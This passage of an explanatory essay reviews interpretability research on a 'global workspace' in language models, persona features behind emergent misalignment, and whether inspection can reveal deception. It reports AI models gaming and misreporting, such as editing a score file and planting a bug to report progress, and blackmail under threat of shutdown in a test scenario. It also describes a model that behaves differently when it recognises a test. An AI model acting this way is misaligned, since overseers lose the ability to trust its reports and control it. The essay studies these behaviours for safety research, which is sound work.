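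The pattern for "spider" might contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the series of layers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

They also tested whether these patterns matter more than the rest of the activity. They found the full pattern for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made of lens patterns and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in the full pattern, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when the researchers held the lens part fixed.

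The same representation can also serve several tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected, such as small numbers.

### What bypasses the workspace

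The researchers called the set of these representations the J-space. About 25 word patterns in the J-space are active at any point in a text, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Much of the model's work does not depend on them.

For example, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The model evidently contained the information about the language in two forms and used only one of them for writing.

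Line lengths gave a similar result. The model can break a line at the right width, which requires it to keep track of the number of characters, but no number appears in the J-space when it does this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear there, and changing them from the forties to the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same change did not affect where the model broke the line.

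The researchers then suppressed the ten strongest word patterns at every point in the text, across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on the two-step questions dropped almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly fell. The model still did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, because it could store in the text what it could no longer keep in the J-space. Anthropic's summary, which says the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", is therefore too sweeping.

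### Whether the workspace is an agent

The J-space looks more like a central part than anything else found in a language model, but it works more like a noticeboard than a manager. Some parts of the network write "spider" there, and others read it and supply the number of legs. Nobody has found a part that reads the whole board and decides what to do. Measured against the three senses of an intelligent part, the J-space can hold elements of a model or a plan, including a rhyme word chosen in advance, but there is no evidence that it chooses between options or understands anything by itself.

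An inner agent might still decide what goes on the board. Something has to put the length of a line there when a question calls for it and leave it out otherwise, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know what does this. One of their experiments suggests that part of the process could be simple. They gave the model an artificial word made by blending the input patterns of two countries. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity settled close to one country or the other. Mutual suppression like that in the Sokoban network could produce this result without an inner agent choosing between the countries.

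The workspace also exists before the model has a consistent point of view. Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it to behave as an assistant. The researchers compared the model after each stage, using a message from someone who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and whose pain had gone. Before the user had asked for anything, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the finished assistant, but only words such as "pain" and "now" in the earlier version. If the workspace were itself the agent, one would not expect it to work before the model had the assistant's concerns.

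*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) contains three invited replies. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, called the finding a landmark but noted several differences from the brain. Their theory predicts special workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of patterns across ordinary units that also carry other information. The brain also sustains its workspace by sending signals in loops, whereas a language model can return to a thought only by writing something and reading it back.

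Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long were more cautious about the word "workspace". They distinguished three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model has a set of representations that it can report and reason with.
2. Shared mechanisms join these representations into a single stream.
3. The stream connects specialised modules in the way the brain theory describes.

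They thought the evidence was strong for the first claim but only suggestive for the second. The representations used for arithmetic and for creative writing, for instance, might reach other parts of the network by separate mechanisms and have little effect on each other. The lens selects patterns by their influence on later words, so it is not very surprising that those patterns are influential. On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the model has separate modules.

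The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the attention heads that copy J-space patterns from one point in the text to another. When the researchers switched off 1 per cent of the heads in the relevant layers, the model's success rate in reporting a concept they had planted fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while its next-word choice changed at only 5 per cent of positions. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues found the evidence about these heads inconclusive, because it rests on averages and each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

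If only the first claim is true, "the workspace" is an observer's name for many separate mechanisms, and there is even less reason to consider it a central agent. Outsiders can investigate this on models with public weights. The third reply, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes a replication of some of the findings on such a model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another.

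### Traits that a single feature can control

Traits such as honesty and malice affect what a model does across many tasks. Some such traits still depend heavily on a part of the model that researchers can find.

Researchers discovered by accident that language models trained further on insecure computer code also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, reports the same effect after training on wrong answers in other fields. It traces the effect to features that represent kinds of character, or personas. Strengthening the most important one, a "toxic persona" feature, made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Researchers could sometimes detect the problem from this feature before tests of the model's answers showed anything wrong.

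A likely explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. Training it on bad code strengthens the pattern for a bad character, which then affects its answers on everything else. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this account on four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model produced harmful behaviour in up to 62 per cent of cases, and adjusting single features in a misaligned model nearly restored normal behaviour. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

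A feature found in a model that already misbehaves could be a symptom rather than a cause. To address this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant patterns before the harmful training begins and compares the effect of changing them with the effect of changing random patterns of the same size.

Researchers still disagree about how to describe the change. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. It proposes repeating the training while forcing the model to preserve its old responses when playing a range of characters. If the assistant still turned harmful, a shift towards a bad character would be enough to explain the effect.

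Even if a persona feature causes the behaviour, it may only switch the behaviour on, as the sex hormones do in Ashby's example. The switch can be located, but the ability to write a threat or a computer virus is spread through the rest of the network.

Gurnee and colleagues found a less compact basis for honesty. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it on tasks without interruptions. In 27 of these, an agent had failed to find a software bug, planted one itself and now had to report its progress. The training cut the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers suppressed 176 word patterns related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, although the same suppression had no effect on the original model. In a second test, in which the model had instructions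 to deceive users, suppression undid only part of the improvement, so some of the model's honesty there must have depended on something else.

### Deception without a deceptive part

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that general reasoning could produce deception in a system with no deceptive part. If he is right, someone could inspect every component of a system that deceives people and find none that serves to deceive.

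A simple program shows how this could happen. Suppose its job is to get a product approved, and the product has passed eleven tests and failed a twelfth, which concerned safety. One component estimates how likely a reader is to approve after reading each of three summaries, and another sends the summary with the highest estimate:

| Summary | Trusting reader | Reader who checks |
|---|---|---|
| "It failed a safety test" | 20% | 40% |
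| "Results are encouraging" | 50% | 10% |
| "It passed eleven tests" | 80% | 5% |

If the reader is trusting, the program sends the third summary, which is true but will probably lead the reader to conclude that the product passed everything. Neither component is specific to deception, since the program would need the same estimates to write a clear explanation and could use the same selector to choose a train. If the reader checks all the results and distrusts anyone who hides a failure, the unchanged program sends the honest summary. Whether the program misleads therefore depends partly on the reader, much as the right movement of the tongue depends on the jaws.

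The third summary contains no false statements, so removing the program's ability to make them would not stop the deception. Removing its ability to predict readers would, but the program would then be useless at explaining anything.

Those who expect to find locatable parts can reasonably reply that a system that misleads people by general reasoning still has to do that reasoning somewhere. To predict the reader's reaction, it may need to represent both that the product failed a test and that the reader will believe it did not. An inspector who found those two representations together would have found the deception, although neither is a deceptive part. In a language model, this kind of flexible reasoning seems to go through the J-space, where an inspector can read some of it with the lens.

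Gurnee and colleagues report examples from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, none of which depended on researchers training the model to misbehave. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another, the model failed to find a bug and decided to plant one. The lens showed "fake" when the model wrote that it would "add" the bug, before its text had mentioned any deception.

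These cases weaken the claim that an inspector would find nothing, but they do not refute it. The researchers presented cases in which the lens had revealed something, and nobody knows how often similar behaviour leaves no readable trace. With enough records of past decisions, the program in the example might also estimate approval directly from the wording. It would then mislead the reader without representing what the reader believes.

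### What inspection can and cannot establish

Changing a part of a model can show that the part affects the model's behaviour in the situations tested. This can be useful even if the part only turns a behaviour on or off. A toxic persona feature that grows stronger during training is a reason to stop and investigate, whatever the model's answers look like.

Finding no such part is much weaker evidence. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch every harmful plan. A plan might involve a concept that has no single word, which the lens would show poorly or not at all. Bad behaviour that a model had practised often enough might also become routine and bypass the J-space, as counting characters does.

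Even when a trait leaves a trace inside a model, the trace may appear only in some situations. In one experiment, researchers examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during earlier training. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the J-space as the model began to answer, even when there was no test to cheat on. On requests that did not involve code, the lens showed no sign of the problem, so an inspector who examined the model only during ordinary conversation would have missed it.

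Some failures appear only when several systems work together. Suppose one assistant shortens a safety report to three sentences and leaves out a warning to save space. A second assistant, which never sees the full report, turns the summary into an announcement that the product is safe. Each does its job reasonably well, and inspecting either one might reveal no intention to mislead. The fault lies in how they are connected, just as two stable units can become unstable when joined the wrong way. To find it, someone has to run both assistants together and compare the announcement with the original report.

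Tests of the whole system also have a weakness, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed word patterns such as "fictional" and "simulation", that figure fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

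In most runs the model still refused, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. But the original result of zero was more reassuring than it should have been. Even if all 180 runs were independent, zero attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 1.7 per cent. That estimate also applies to a real company only if the model would behave the same way there, and more runs of the same test could not show that it would. Looking inside the model showed that, in some runs, it would have behaved worse if it had taken the situation as real.
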